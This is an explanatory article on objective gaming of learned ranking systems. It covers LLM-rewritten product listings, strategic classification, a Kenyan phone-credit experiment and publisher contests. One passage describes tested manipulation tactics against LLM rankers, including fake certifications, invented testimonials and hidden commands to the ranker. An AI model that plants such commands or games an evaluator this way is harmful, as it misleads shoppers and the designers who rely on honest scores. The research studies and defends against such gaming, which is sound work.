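# Strategic agents optimizing against learned ranking systems as a model of objective gaming

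## What does it mean to optimize against a learned ranking system?

A learned ranking system orders items by a rule that a computer has fitted to data. Search engines rank web pages this way, online shops rank products, and schools and lenders score people. A high rank usually brings money or opportunity, so whoever benefits from an item's rank has a reason to change the item until it ranks higher. Some of these changes also serve the ranking's purpose, but others only raise the rank. The second kind is objective gaming, which means raising a measured score without delivering what the score was supposed to measure.

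### Sellers, pages and a language model

An online shop might let customers write their requests in ordinary sentences. One customer asks for a toaster that is better than the $25 kind and will not throw the toast on the floor. A retrieval program picks out ten listings. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, then reads the request and ranks the listings. The seller ranked seventh uses another language model to rewrite its listing.

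Bagga, Farias and colleagues (2025) tested this case experimentally in *E-GEO*. They collected 13,746 requests from a Reddit forum about durable goods and paired each with ten Amazon listings. For each of 2,000 test requests, they picked one listing at random, had a language model rewrite it, and used the same ranking model to rank the ten products again. They withheld the request from the rewriting model, because a real seller cannot know what future shoppers will ask, and required it to keep to the facts.

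When told in one sentence to make a listing rank higher, GPT-5 raised it by an average of 0.56 of a place across five ranking models, while the older and smaller GPT-4o-mini lowered it by 0.36. Listings fell much further when GPT-4.1 recast them as advertisements (1.2 to 2.3 places, depending on the ranking model) or as short stories (more than four places). Bagga and colleagues then had another language model revise the rewriting instructions after each batch, based on the results. This improved 63 of the 75 combinations of instruction and ranking model. The fifteen starting instructions were very different, but after revision they were much alike, directing the rewriter to keep the facts, use the words a likely buyer would use, and make the text easy to scan.

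*AI Shopping Agents Are Starting To Buy* (Park, 2026) reports that shopping assistants built on language models now research and shortlist products and have begun to buy them. The industry calls these assistants "agents", but in the theory of strategic behaviour the agent is whoever changes an item to raise its score. Here that is the seller, or the model that rewrites listings for the seller. The ranker is the language model that orders the listings, and the designer is the shop that built and deployed the ranker.

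The shop wants shoppers to find a toaster that suits them. It cannot observe this directly when it ranks listings, so it relies on a score, which here is the position the ranker gives each listing. A seller who changes a listing has to pay for the rewrite, and also risks returns from disappointed buyers and the shop removing the page.

### Gaming and improvement

A change is gaming if it raises the score without serving the goal, and improvement if it raises the score by serving the goal. A seller who invents an award for the toaster is gaming. A seller who adds the slot width that the old listing left out is improving the page, since shoppers can now tell whether a bagel will fit. The toaster is the same in both cases. (Building a better toaster would be improvement too, at a much higher cost.)

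Podimata (2025), in *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality*, explains the distinction in terms of features, the measurable properties a rule takes as input. Some features are causal, so a student who studies more to pass an admission threshold becomes a better student. Others are only proxies, so opening more credit cards to raise a credit score doesn't make someone more likely to repay a loan.

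Others define gaming differently. *Web Spam Taxonomy* (Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina) defines web spamming by intent, as actions meant to mislead search engines into ranking pages higher than they deserve. Google's spam policies also rely largely on purpose. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) counts methods as gaming if they give an unintended advantage, even if they break no rule and involve no dishonesty. By this definition, a seller who writes "durable" eight times about a durable toaster could be gaming the ranking without lying.

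None of these tests is easy to apply to a single edit. Search Engine Roundtable's *Web Spam (spamdexing) Taxonomy* (2004) quoted a Stanford paper that counted any action as spam if it was meant to boost a page's rank without adding to its true value, and asked whether putting a keyword in a page title would then be spam. The answer depends on whether the keyword helps anyone find what they were looking for. Some of the theory avoids the problem by assumption. *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification* (2026), for instance, considers only "white-hat" edits, which do not degrade the document, and excludes "black-hat" edits such as spam.

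Bagga and colleagues tried to separate the two by experiment. They wrote fourteen manipulative rewriting instructions, calling for tactics such as fake certifications, invented testimonials and hidden commands to the ranker. They also told every ranker to mark down listings that looked misleading and to name them. The rewrites that the rankers flagged most often tended to lose places. An automated search for instructions that would rank well and escape the flag mostly ended in sober, factual prose. One search began with extreme superlatives, which lost 4.14 places with GPT-5 as the ranker, and finished with a gain of 0.52.

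Bagga and colleagues conclude that, in their setting, gains in rank come from better content. However, their evidence relies on the rankers' own flags for manipulative content, and no shopper reported whether the new order led to a better purchase.

### Best responses and equilibria

A seller's best response is the change that brings the most benefit net of cost, given the ranker and what the other sellers do. In Podimata's notation, an agent whose item starts as x and who faces a rule f picks the new version x̂ that maximizes

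value(x̂; f) − cost(x, x̂).

For the toaster seller, the value is the extra profit from a higher ranking. If no rewrite would earn back its cost, the seller's best response is to leave the page unchanged.

Each agent's payoff depends on what the others do because places in the ranking are scarce. Suppose two sellers offer equally good toasters, first place is worth $1,000 a month and second place nothing, and rewriting a listing costs $200. If neither rewrites, each has an even chance of first place and expects $500. If only one rewrites, it takes first place and keeps $800, while its rival gets nothing. If both rewrite, each again has an even chance of first place but expects only $300. Rewriting pays better whatever the rival does, so both rewrite.

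That outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no agent gains by changing its own choice alone. Both sellers are poorer than if neither had begun, but neither would gain by stopping alone. *On the Power of Strategic Corpus Enrichment in Content Creation Games* (Nachimovsky and Tennenholtz, 2025) applies the same idea to publishers who divide one document among several search topics. The documents are in equilibrium when no publisher could win more topics by changing its own document, though such an equilibrium does not always exist.

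The shop is also a player, and it moves first. In a Stackelberg game, one side commits to a strategy and the other responds. Hardt and colleagues call the two sides Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting Contestant. Contestant sees the rule and decides whether a change that would get it accepted is worth making. Jury wants to judge Contestant correctly as it was before the change, so it should anticipate Contestant's response when choosing the rule.

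The shop could do the same. Suppose it commits in advance to checking every altered claim, and the paperwork raises the cost of a rewrite to $600. A seller who rewrites alone now keeps $400, less than the $500 from not rewriting, so sellers stop competing through rewrites. This also prevents the honest rewrite that would have added the slot width.

### Why a fitted score is exposed

Hardt and colleagues begin with an example from school admissions. Researchers had found that the number of books in a household correlates with a child's success at school, so a rule fitted to past students would give weight to books. But books are cheap, and parents who learn of the rule can buy large numbers of books that nobody reads.

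The original correlation was real, but it held in the data because nobody was buying books to impress an admissions office when researchers measured it. Machine learning relies on new cases following the same distribution as the training examples, and attaching a reward to the rule changes the distribution of new cases. Hardt and colleagues connect this to Goodhart's law, the warning that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it.

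Sellers can game the toaster rankings in the same way. Suppose that in the shop's past data, careful manufacturers wrote full, tidy listings and careless ones did not. A ranker fitted to that data will place tidy listings higher, and at first this will correctly favor careful manufacturers. Once any seller can get a tidy listing from a chatbot with almost no effort, tidiness will mostly show that the seller used a chatbot. A feature is more exposed to gaming the more easily sellers can change it without changing the product. Layout and wording are very easy to change, while several hundred honest reviews are hard to get without a better product.

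A shop that uses a general-purpose language model as its ranker may not know which features affect the ranking. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) showed three language models a mock shop page with eight products in two rows of four, placed in random order. All three favoured the top row, other things equal. GPT-4.1 also favoured the leftmost column, while Claude Sonnet 4 favoured the middle two. Telling a model to ignore position made no significant difference, and an update to Gemini 2.5 Flash switched its preference from the bottom row to the top. These models are no longer current, but the update result suggests that such preferences can change without anyone intending it.

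The shop decides where a product sits on the page, but the seller controls the wording of the listing, and Allouah and colleagues found that changing the wording can also increase a product's share of purchases. They gave a seller's language model data on competitors' sales and had it rewrite one product's description once. In a quarter of the experiments the product's share of purchases rose significantly, and the average gain was between 2.5 and 6 percentage points, depending on the buying model.

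Hiding the rule gives only limited protection. Hardt and colleagues point out that information about a classifier leaks, and that outsiders can often infer its rule from its decisions. This is even easier for sellers who face a language-model ranker, because they can query a publicly available model as a stand-in. Mordo, Dekel and colleagues (2025), in *RLRF*, trained language models to climb rankings using only the order of the documents, without the ranker's scores or internals.

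### Three sources of change

After the shop puts its ranker to work, the results can change for three reasons, and each can operate without the other two.

Bagga and colleagues isolate how sellers respond to a fixed ranker. They keep the ranker and nine listings the same while one seller edits its own listing, so any change in ranking comes from that edit. They say they do not know whether many sellers doing this at once would lead to an arms race or a settled equilibrium.

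Sellers respond to each other. An unchanged listing can fall from second place to sixth because four rivals rewrote theirs, which gives its seller a new reason to edit. *Welfare-Enhancing Mechanism Design for Agent Ecosystems* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market of a hundred websites in which a language model chooses which sites to consult from short profiles that the sites supply. A tenth of the sites keep rewriting their profiles. The language model and the sites' documents stay the same, so changes in the outcome come from the rewriting. *CHASE* (Gao, Su and colleagues, 2026) studies a simpler case, in which simulated creators repeatedly edit toward the features of the current winners under a fixed ranker, and none of them tries to anticipate a rival. The population still shifts, which changes the set of winners that everyone is copying.

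The designer retrains the ranker on clicks and purchases from the pages sellers have rewritten. The new ranker weighs features differently, and sellers adjust to it. Performative prediction is the theory of this loop, in which deploying a model changes the data later used to evaluate or retrain it.

In a working shop, all three can happen at once. If shoppers start getting worse toasters, the shop can't tell from sales figures alone which one is the cause.

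### From keyword stuffing to generative engines

Website owners began tuning pages for search engines in the mid-1990s. Early engines treated a page as little more than a bag of words, ignoring their order, as Mordo and colleagues recount, so owners stuffed pages with keywords. Google, founded in 1998, also weighed the links between pages, and owners began buying, selling and swapping links. Later engines compare the meanings of queries and pages, which makes repeating keywords less useful, and language models have made it easy to produce fluent text on any subject. Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) set out a policy against generating pages in bulk mainly to manipulate rankings, whether people or machines write them. Owners now also target generative engines, search systems in which a language model reads retrieved pages and writes an answer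 that cites some of them. Google clarified on May 15, 2026 that its spam policies also cover AI-generated answers, according to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode*.

### Why researchers use rankings to study gaming

Rankings are useful for studying objective gaming because many agents take part, their incentive is clear, and researchers can measure the score separately from something close to the goal. In the simulation by Guo and colleagues, sites that rewrote their profiles gained 48.6% more exposure over 60 active days, while the quality of the language model's site choices was 1.25 points lower than in the same market without rewriting. Gao and colleagues have one language model rank documents and a model from a different family judge their quality, and they check the judge against human raters. They also relate their work to research on reward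 models, which are trained to predict preferences and then used to score another model's outputs during training. They note that optimization in that research changes the model producing the outputs, whereas in a ranking contest outside agents change the documents given to a fixed evaluator.

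## How does a single agent respond to a fixed scoring rule, and can the designer plan for it?

In the simplest case of gaming, one agent faces a fixed rule. No rival edits its own page and nobody refits the model, so the agent only has to decide whether a better result is worth what it takes to get it. Strategic classification, the theory of this case, grew out of the Jury and Contestant game of Hardt and colleagues. It usually deals with classifiers, which accept or reject, rather than full rankings. Ranking is close to classification when only the top places matter, because an item then either makes the first page or does not.

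### The designer's problem

The designer publishes a rule f, and an agent with features x may then change them to x′ at a cost c(x, x′). The designer sees only x′. If acceptance is worth b, the agent's best response is the x′ that maximizes

b·f(x′) − c(x, x′),

where f(x′) is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. An agent that already passes has no reason to move. An agent that fails looks for the cheapest change that would get it accepted, and makes that change if it costs less than b. Going further would bring no extra benefit, so the agents who move end up right at the boundary.

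The designer wants f(x′), the decision after the move, to match the truth about x. Since x′ depends on f, the designer has to judge every candidate rule by the moves it would provoke. The agent's true quality stays the same throughout, so every move counts as gaming. (Agents who really improve need a different model.)

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight note in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025) that finding even a nearly optimal classifier is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known algorithm does it efficiently for large problems. Podimata describes an important exception, found by Hardt and colleagues, in which costs are separable, so that c(x, x′) = c(x′) − c(x). Each version of an item has its own cost, and an agent moving to a higher-cost version bears the difference.

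With separable costs, each version an agent could present has a level on a single scale. Suppose the lowest version that a rule accepts is at level p. An agent can reach that version if it starts at p − b or higher, where b is the most it can raise its level. So however complicated the rule is, it accepts the agents who started at or above some threshold, and the designer only has to choose that threshold.

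### A cut-off that anticipates gaming

Suppose a training course admits applicants by a test score between 0 and 1. Without coaching, scores are spread evenly over that range, and applicants who would score 0.5 or more are qualified. A place is worth 1 to each applicant. Coaching teaches nothing useful but raises a score at a cost of 5 per unit, so an applicant will pay for an increase of at most 0.2.

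If no one were coached, a cut-off of 0.5 would admit only the qualified applicants and all of them. But once the course announces that cut-off, everyone who starts at 0.3 or above gets in, including unqualified applicants who make up 20% of all applicants. The course can correct for this by raising the cut-off to 0.7. Someone who starts at 0.49 would have to pay 1.05 to reach 0.7 and gives up, while anyone who starts at 0.5 or more can get there for 1 or less. The course then admits exactly the qualified applicants.

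Raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.7 doesn't reduce the amount of gaming. With either cut-off, 20% of applicants buy coaching and pay 0.5 on average. But the buyers, who were all unqualified at 0.5, are now all qualified applicants who need coaching because the course raised the cut-off to keep unqualified applicants out.

Now suppose AI help cuts the cost to 2 per unit, so that it is worthwhile for an applicant to gain up to 0.5. The cut-off of 0.7 then admits everyone who starts at 0.2 or above, including unqualified applicants who make up 30% of the pool. Only a cut-off of 1.0, a perfect score, separates qualified from unqualified applicants. If the cost falls below 2, no cut-off separates them, because it becomes worthwhile for someone who starts just under 0.5 to reach a perfect score. The course would then need a harder test with a higher maximum score, or another kind of evidence.

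| Cost per unit | Cut-off | Applicants admitted unqualified | Average cost to a qualified applicant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 0 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 10% | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 0% | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 30% | 0.08 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0% | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 1.0 | 17% | 0.38 |

### The burden on honest agents

The last column shows the average cost to qualified people of being accepted, which Milli, Miller and colleagues call the social burden in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2019). They proved that when a designer gains by making a rule more robust to gaming, the social burden also rises.

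In the course example, the burden on qualified applicants grows faster as the cut-off approaches 0.7. Raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.6 halves the wrongful admissions and costs qualified applicants 0.05 on average. Raising it to 0.7 eliminates the rest but costs them another 0.15. Stopping at 0.6 might be reasonable if the designer cares about what applicants spend.

When gaming gets cheaper, a cut-off that separates the groups exactly puts a larger burden on qualified applicants. That burden equals 1 divided by the cost per unit, so it is 0.2 when coaching costs 5 and 0.5 when AI help costs 2. Each unit is cheaper, but the cut-off is higher, so more qualified applicants start below it and they have further to go. The share who have to pay rises from two in five to practically all of them.

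The basic model counts only wrong decisions, so it gives the designer no reason to care how much agents spend on manipulation. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, allow for an extra term that penalizes the designer for this spending. They point out that a firm may be content for everyone to waste effort gaming a test as long as the results sort people well, while someone concerned with general welfare may not be.

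So far every applicant has faced the same price. Now suppose half can get the AI help at 2 per unit and half must pay 5 for coaching. No cut-off classifies everyone correctly, and any cut-off from 0.7 to 1.0 misclassifies 15% of applicants. At 0.7, the mistakes are all unqualified people who had the cheap help, while at 1.0 they are all qualified people who did not have it. Milli and colleagues also found that strategic classification can disproportionately burden disadvantaged groups.

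These differences between people also make a gamed score uninformative, because if everyone raised their score by the same amount, the designer could subtract it. Björkegren and colleagues use the term "manipulation noise" for differences in people's ability to game that the designer cannot see. But gaming can make predictions more accurate if the people who find a behaviour easy to change are mostly the ones the designer wants, because a change in that behaviour is then itself a good sign.

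### When the designer does not know the cost

The course needs to know what coaching costs to choose the right cut-off. If it believes the cost is 5 when it is really 2, it sets the cut-off at 0.7 and wrongly admits 30% of all applicants. If it believes the cost is 2 when it is really 5, it requires a perfect score and rejects the 60% of qualified applicants who start below 0.8. If it knows only that the cost is between 2 and 5, a cut-off of 0.85 limits wrong decisions to at most 15% of all applicants.

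The designer's own decisions can also change the cost. After American colleges made admissions tests optional during the COVID-19 pandemic, demand and prices for test preparation fell, and families spent more on essay coaching and extracurricular activities. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh, 2026) uses this example to motivate a model with two rounds of applicants.

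In the first round, a college knows how hard it is for applicants to change each feature and announces how much weight it will give each one. Those weights affect how hard the changes will be for the next applicants, but the college knows only the range of possible difficulty. It therefore chooses the first weights with the worst case in mind. When the second round begins, it learns how hard the changes are now and chooses new weights.

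In simulations, some using real admissions data, Alhanouti and colleagues compared this college with one that ignored its effect on future costs. The forward-looking college did somewhat worse in the first round but better overall. Part of the gain came from preparing for a range of costs, and part came from the first rule, which shifted costs in a way that made later gaming harder. No real applicants took part, so the size of this second effect depends on how costs respond to the rule in the model.

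### Who moves first

In a Stackelberg game, the designer's advantage comes from committing to a rule. Once the course has used a cut-off of 0.7, qualified applicants who started lower have all moved up to 0.7 and the unqualified have stayed below 0.5, so there are no scores in between. If the course then switched to 0.55, next year's applicants would buy coaching from 0.35 up, and 15% of them would get in unqualified. The existing data would not reveal this problem, because in that data a cut-off of 0.55 appears to work just as well and be kinder. Björkegren and colleagues make the same point about fitted models, noting that an ordinary model trained on data from a well-chosen robust rule may learn a different rule and lose the benefit.

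Sometimes the agents effectively move first. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues argue in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (2021) that the order depends on how quickly each side adapts. If a search engine updates its ranker every day and publishers rewrite their pages twice a year, the publishers in effect commit first and the search engine responds. Zrnic and colleagues found that this reversal can leave both sides better off in some standard settings.

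A designer can also gain by unexpectedly changing the rule after agents have responded to it. Suppose applicants aim for an announced cut-off of 0.5, but the course can still change it after the test. A fifth of the applicants would score exactly 0.5, and the course could reject them all by raising the cut-off very slightly, without affecting the qualified applicants. This would not work for long, because applicants who expected it would aim higher or save their money.

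### A field experiment in Kenya

This theory is useful only if people respond to rules roughly as it predicts and designers can estimate how hard it is for people to change their behavior. Björkegren and colleagues tested both conditions with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. They modeled their experiment on digital credit, in which lenders decide on small loans by scoring how applicants use their phones. About 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding at the time. Gaming was already a problem. One fraudster had used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's rules and then taken $30,000 in a day.

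Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid people based on what an app predicted about them. The app recorded more than 1,000 features of phone use, such as the number of calls and texts, battery level and location. People earned 100 Kenyan shillings (about a dollar) a week for uploading this data, and could earn a separate reward through a weekly "challenge".

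In control weeks, the reward did not depend on behaviour, so the data showed how each person normally used the phone. The researchers combined this data with a survey of traits such as income to see which habits predicted which traits. In other weeks, they paid for a single randomly chosen behaviour at a random rate, for example 12 shillings per incoming call. Some rates were negative, so people lost money by doing more of the behaviour. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) report in the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* that they kept each payment between 50 and 250 shillings, and later raised the maximum to 1,000.

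People often find better ways to game a scoring rule over time. To allow for this, Björkegren and colleagues asked focus groups how best to change each behaviour, and discussed ways to do so with participants when they joined.

**Estimating the costs.** The model assumes that changing a behaviour from x to x′ costs ½k(x′ − x)², so the first few extra texts cost almost nothing and each later one costs more. If a rule pays β per action, the best response is to increase the behaviour by β/k. Because the researchers set β at random and observed the change in behaviour, they could estimate k.

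The estimates of Björkegren and colleagues imply that paying people one cent per text sent would lead to about 29 extra texts a week, while paying one cent per call made would lead to only two extra calls. Incoming calls were harder to change than outgoing ones. People who rated their technical skills as advanced found manipulation 9% easier on average, but much larger differences between people were unexplained. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found manipulation twice as easy as someone at the 10th.

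**Building the rule.** An ordinary linear regression chooses an intercept α and a weight β to minimize the average of

(y − α − βx)²,

where y is the payment the designer would like to make. The strategy-robust version minimizes the average of

(y − α − β(x + β/k))².

The added β/k is the change in behaviour that the rule will cause. With several behaviours, each has its own weight and cost, and the calculation also averages over people's different abilities to manipulate. Unlike in the course example, the payment rises smoothly with the score, so everyone has a reason to change their behaviour a little.

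The robust rule is less accurate than ordinary regression on the data used to fit it. In a simulation where half the population found manipulation ten times easier than the other half, ordinary regression had a squared error of 0.25 on the original data and 4,198 once people responded to the rule. The robust rule had an error of 7.27 on the original data and 6.86 afterwards.

In the real experiment, the ordinary method was LASSO, a form of regression that drops weak predictors. To predict income, it added 0.625 cents for each call made and 0.065 for each text received, and subtracted 0.395 for each text sent. The robust rule kept most of the weight on calls (0.542) but reduced the penalty on sent texts from 0.395 to 0.107. It also replaced texts received with evening texts, which were somewhat harder to manipulate. It still included sent texts because even an easily changed behaviour can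 carry some information.

The last phase tested the two rules. The app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings if it guessed that they had a certain trait, such as a high income. The researchers randomly assigned each person the LASSO rule or the robust rule, and either hid the rule or disclosed it. People who saw the rule got its rounded weights, such as 5 shillings for every 10 calls, and a calculator that showed what different behaviour would earn.

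Participants were poor at guessing a hidden rule. Only 38.5% of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the direction the rule rewarded, compared with 75.4% when participants could see the rule. The researchers measured error as the root mean squared difference between what the rule paid and what it should have paid given the person's actual trait. The results below pool all the traits.

| Rule | Error in control weeks | Error with the rule hidden | Error with the rule disclosed |
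| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LASSO | $3.66 | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Strategy-robust | $3.74 | $3.71 | $4.13 |

When the rules were disclosed, the robust rule's error was 11% lower than the LASSO rule's (p = 0.021). The difference was small and not clearly distinguishable from chance when the rules were hidden (p = 0.089). Disclosing the LASSO rule raised its error by 23%, while the disclosed robust rule's error was only 9.3% higher than the hidden LASSO rule's. For income alone, the robust rule's error was $3.48 and the LASSO rule's was $3.68, but each group had fewer than 100 person-weeks, so this difference could easily be chance (p = 0.495).

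Neither rule predicted people's characteristics well. Phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income or in intelligence-test results, and the typical error was about as large as the average payment. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how much gaming reduces accuracy than about whether such scores are worth using.

The 11% may also be higher than a designer should expect elsewhere. Björkegren and colleagues chose which traits to test partly because the two rules differed enough on them, which favours traits where gaming matters. On the other hand, minor estimation mistakes made the deployed rules slightly worse than they could have been. By their model, the median rule delivered 90% of the possible improvement. Some participants had earlier helped provide the cost estimates for the same behaviours the final rules judged them on. Excluding them made little difference,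 with errors of $4.68 for LASSO and $4.11 for the robust rule.

The behavioural model was better at comparing rules than at predicting their errors. It predicted an error of $7.78 for the disclosed LASSO rule, far above the actual $4.64, but its prediction of $4.02 for the robust rule was close to the actual $4.13. Björkegren and colleagues infer that the method works by avoiding weights that lead to heavy gaming, and that a designer may not need to know precisely how hard each behaviour is to manipulate to do this.

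They also tried a much cheaper way to estimate costs than months of random payments. They asked 171 people, mostly online survey workers in the United States, to predict how Kenyans would respond to each payment. The resulting estimates had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs. Even so, in a simulation of the income rule, using the survey estimates lowered the error from $3.88 to $3.64, close to the $3.59 achieved with the measured costs. The survey estimates did not improve the results for intelligence.

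## What happens when many agents compete for the same top places?

The training course admitted every applicant who reached the cut-off, so one person's coaching did no harm to anyone else. But a search page has only one first place, so when one publisher rises, another falls. The score a publisher needs therefore depends on its rivals and can keep going up.

### A contest between two publishers

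Suppose two publishers compete for a prize of 1, the value of all the traffic from one search query. Each decides how much effort to put into its page. Effort is measured in the same units as the prize, so an effort of 0.3 costs the publisher 0.3. A page's score equals the effort put into it. The publisher with the higher score wins the whole prize, and the two split it if they tie.

Suppose two publishers compete for a prize worth 1, and the first starts with an effort of 0.10. The second can win with 0.11, for a net gain of 0.89. The first then goes to 0.12, and they keep overtaking each other in small steps. Once their efforts are close to 1, overtaking takes about as much effort as the prize is worth, so whoever is behind does better to drop out. The winner, now unopposed, cuts its effort to 0.01. That makes it worthwhile for the other to return at 0.02, and the cycle repeats.

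This contest has no pure equilibrium, meaning no pair of fixed efforts that both publishers would stick to. If the efforts differ, the leader can spend less and still win. If they are equal and below 1, either publisher can add a little effort and win the whole prize instead of an expected half. If both are at 1, each spends 1 for an expected half and would do better spending nothing.

There is, however, a mixed equilibrium, in which each publisher chooses its effort uniformly at random between 0 and 1. Against such a rival, an effort of x wins with probability x, so the expected profit is x − x = 0 for every x in that range, and neither publisher can do better by choosing differently. Each publisher's effort averages 1/2, so the expected total effort is 1, equal to the whole prize.

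Now suppose the search engine shares exposure in proportion to effort. A publisher that spends x against a rival that spends y earns

x/(x + y) − x.

A publisher's best response to a rival's effort y is x = √y − y, so both are at their best response when each puts in 1/4. Each then gets half the exposure, for a net payoff of 1/4. Raising effort by 0.01 would add slightly less than 0.01 of exposure, so neither publisher gains from the increase. This outcome is also stable. If one publisher starts at 0.04, the other's best response is 0.16, the first then moves to 0.24, and the next response is almost exactly 0.25.

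| | Higher score takes all | Exposure in proportion to effort |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average effort per publisher | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Average profit per publisher | 0 | 1/4 |
| Average effort behind the page a searcher sees | 2/3 | 1/4 |

Lower effort reduces waste if the effort is gaming, but it gives searchers worse pages if the effort goes into research or product testing. The difference in total effort also shrinks as more publishers join. With n publishers sharing exposure, total effort is (n − 1)/n of the prize, or 0.9 of it for ten publishers.

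### Ranking strictly by relevance

Search engines have traditionally followed the probability ranking principle, which orders documents by how likely each is to be relevant to the query. If the documents never change, this ordering generally gives searchers the best results. But a page that is only slightly more relevant than its rival gets the whole benefit of first place.

Madmon, Pipano and colleagues (2023), in *The Search for Stability*, studied what happens when publishers can respond by editing. They represent each document as a point in a space, and what searchers want as another point. The closer a document is to that point, the more relevant it is. Each publisher starts with the document it would most like to publish, and its payoff is

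probability of ranking first − λ × distance from the original document,

where λ measures how costly it is to depart from the original. Publishers know both the ranking rule and exactly what searchers want. Madmon and colleagues defend this assumption for niche subjects, where a few expert publishers know their audience well.

They proved that two publishers who start with the same document, as far as possible from what searchers want, have no pure equilibrium if λ is above 1/2. In simulations of two publishers with random starting points, most runs never settled. The publishers took turns moving just close enough to what searchers wanted to overtake each other, until one gave up and went back toward its original document. The winner then retreated as far as it could without losing first place, which led the loser to compete again. The top result became almost perfectly relevant during each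 race and much less relevant after the retreat.

These cycles occur because publishers can overtake each other by tiny amounts. In *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Information Retrieval Games* (2018), Ben-Porat, Rosenberg and Tennenholtz instead had publishers choose from a finite set of topics. They proved that under relevance ranking, publishers who keep making changes that benefit them reach an equilibrium.

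Even a stable outcome can serve searchers badly. *A Game Theoretic Analysis of the Adversarial Retrieval Setting* (Ben Basat, Tennenholtz and Kurland, 2017) assumes that publishers earn more when their pages are more useful to searchers, which rules out clickbait. Suppose publisher A can write a page worth 1.00 to searchers on topic 1 or one worth 0.99 on topic 2. Publisher B can only write a page worth 0.99 on topic 1. Under strict relevance ranking, A writes on topic 1 and always beats B. Nobody covers topic 2, and searchers get a total of 1.00. If A wrote on topic 2 and B on topic 1, searchers would get 1.98.

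Ben Basat and colleagues proved that the best possible total for searchers can be almost twice what they get in equilibrium, as it is here. They also showed that some randomness can help. If the search engine tosses a coin whenever two pages are nearly equal in quality, A can expect only 0.50 from topic 1 and moves to topic 2. With two publishers, a rule of this kind keeps the best possible total to at most 1.683 times the equilibrium total. Randomness has this advantage only when publishers have different strengths or cover several topics in one document. If each document covers one topic and both publishers write equally well on everything, no rule offers a better guarantee than ranking strictly by relevance.

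### Smoothed ranking rules

A smoothed rule gives the more relevant page more exposure but not all of it, for instance by varying which page comes first from one search to the next. The softmax rule makes each page's exposure proportional to exp(−β × distance), where distance is how far the page is from what searchers want and the designer chooses β. If two pages are at distances 0.1 and 0.2, the closer one gets 52% of the exposure when β is 1, 73% when β is 10, and almost all of it when β is 100.

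In the simulations by Madmon and colleagues, publishers eventually stopped changing their documents under every version of softmax tested. With β at 5 or 10, searchers also got more relevant top results in the long run than under strict relevance ranking. Softmax sometimes puts a less relevant document first, so it would do worse if the documents stayed the same, but at these settings it did better because publishers stopped retreating.

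Publishers were worse off because they had to move further from their original documents. A lower β let them stay closer but gave searchers less relevant results. Softmax also doesn't guarantee stability. Madmon and colleagues constructed a case with β = 5 in which two publishers can repeatedly cycle through the same versions of their documents, with each edit benefiting the publisher who makes it.

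They could prove stability for a linear rule, which starts from equal exposure and adjusts it by how much closer a page is than the average of its rivals. With the steepest allowed slope and squared distances, each publisher's best document is

(what searchers want + λn × original document) / (1 + λn),

whatever the others do. If λ is 0.5, two publishers each move halfway toward what searchers want, but ten publishers move only a sixth of the way. The slope cannot exceed 1/n, because otherwise some pages could receive negative exposure, so the rule gives little reward for relevance when there are many competitors.

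In *On the Convergence of No-Regret Dynamics in Information Retrieval Games*, the same group (Madmon, Pipano and colleagues, 2024) studied publishers who learn by trial and error. A publisher's regret is how much more it would have earned by sticking to the best single document in hindsight. No-regret learning is any method that brings the average regret per round down to zero. The group considered proportional rules, which divide exposure according to a decreasing function g of each page's distance. They proved that if g is concave, the publishers' average documents approach an equilibrium under any no-regret method.

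Concave here means that each further step toward what searchers want adds no more to g than the previous step did. Softmax does not meet this condition, because each step adds more than the one before. The theorem also requires each publisher to learn after every round how small edits would have changed its payoff, and the average documents can settle while the actual ones are still changing.

Another approach keeps strict relevance ranking but adds fixed documents to the collection. Nachimovsky and Tennenholtz apply it to publishers who divide a document among topics. Suppose two publishers each have one unit of attention to spread over four topics, and whoever gives a topic more attention wins it. If each puts 0.5 into each of two topics that the other ignores, they win two each. But either could keep its two topics with 0.01 each and take a third by putting 0.51 into it.

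Now suppose the search engine adds documents that cover every topic at just over 0.25. A publisher needs more than 0.5 to keep its two topics, so it no longer has enough left to take a third. Nachimovsky and Tennenholtz proved that the search engine's designer never needs more fixed documents than there are publishers.

### A competition among students

Most of these results assume that publishers know the ranking rule, but real publishers mostly see only the rankings it produces. Raifer, Raiber and colleagues (2017), in *Information Retrieval Meets Game Theory*, studied this situation both theoretically and with students.

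Raifer and colleagues model publishers who believe that a page's score rises to a single peak along some feature, such as how often the query's words appear, and then falls. The publishers don't know where the peak is. If a page at 0.2 on this scale loses to one at 0.6, the peak must be above 0.2, so the loser gains nothing by moving down. Raifer and colleagues proved that the model has an equilibrium in which each publisher keeps its worst-case regret as low as possible. In this equilibrium, losers move toward the previous winner and winners leave their pages alone.

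They then ran a competition with 52 students in an information retrieval course. It covered 31 queries, such as "used car parts" and "cheap internet", and lasted eight rounds. Each student competed on three queries, nearly always against four others, writing plain-text documents of up to 150 words. The students started with one example of a relevant document. After each round they saw how everyone's documents had ranked, but they never learned the ranking rule, a machine-learned model with 25 features. High ranks earned extra credit toward the exam.

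First place changed hands often. Most students never held it for more than three rounds in a row on any query, and only two never won.

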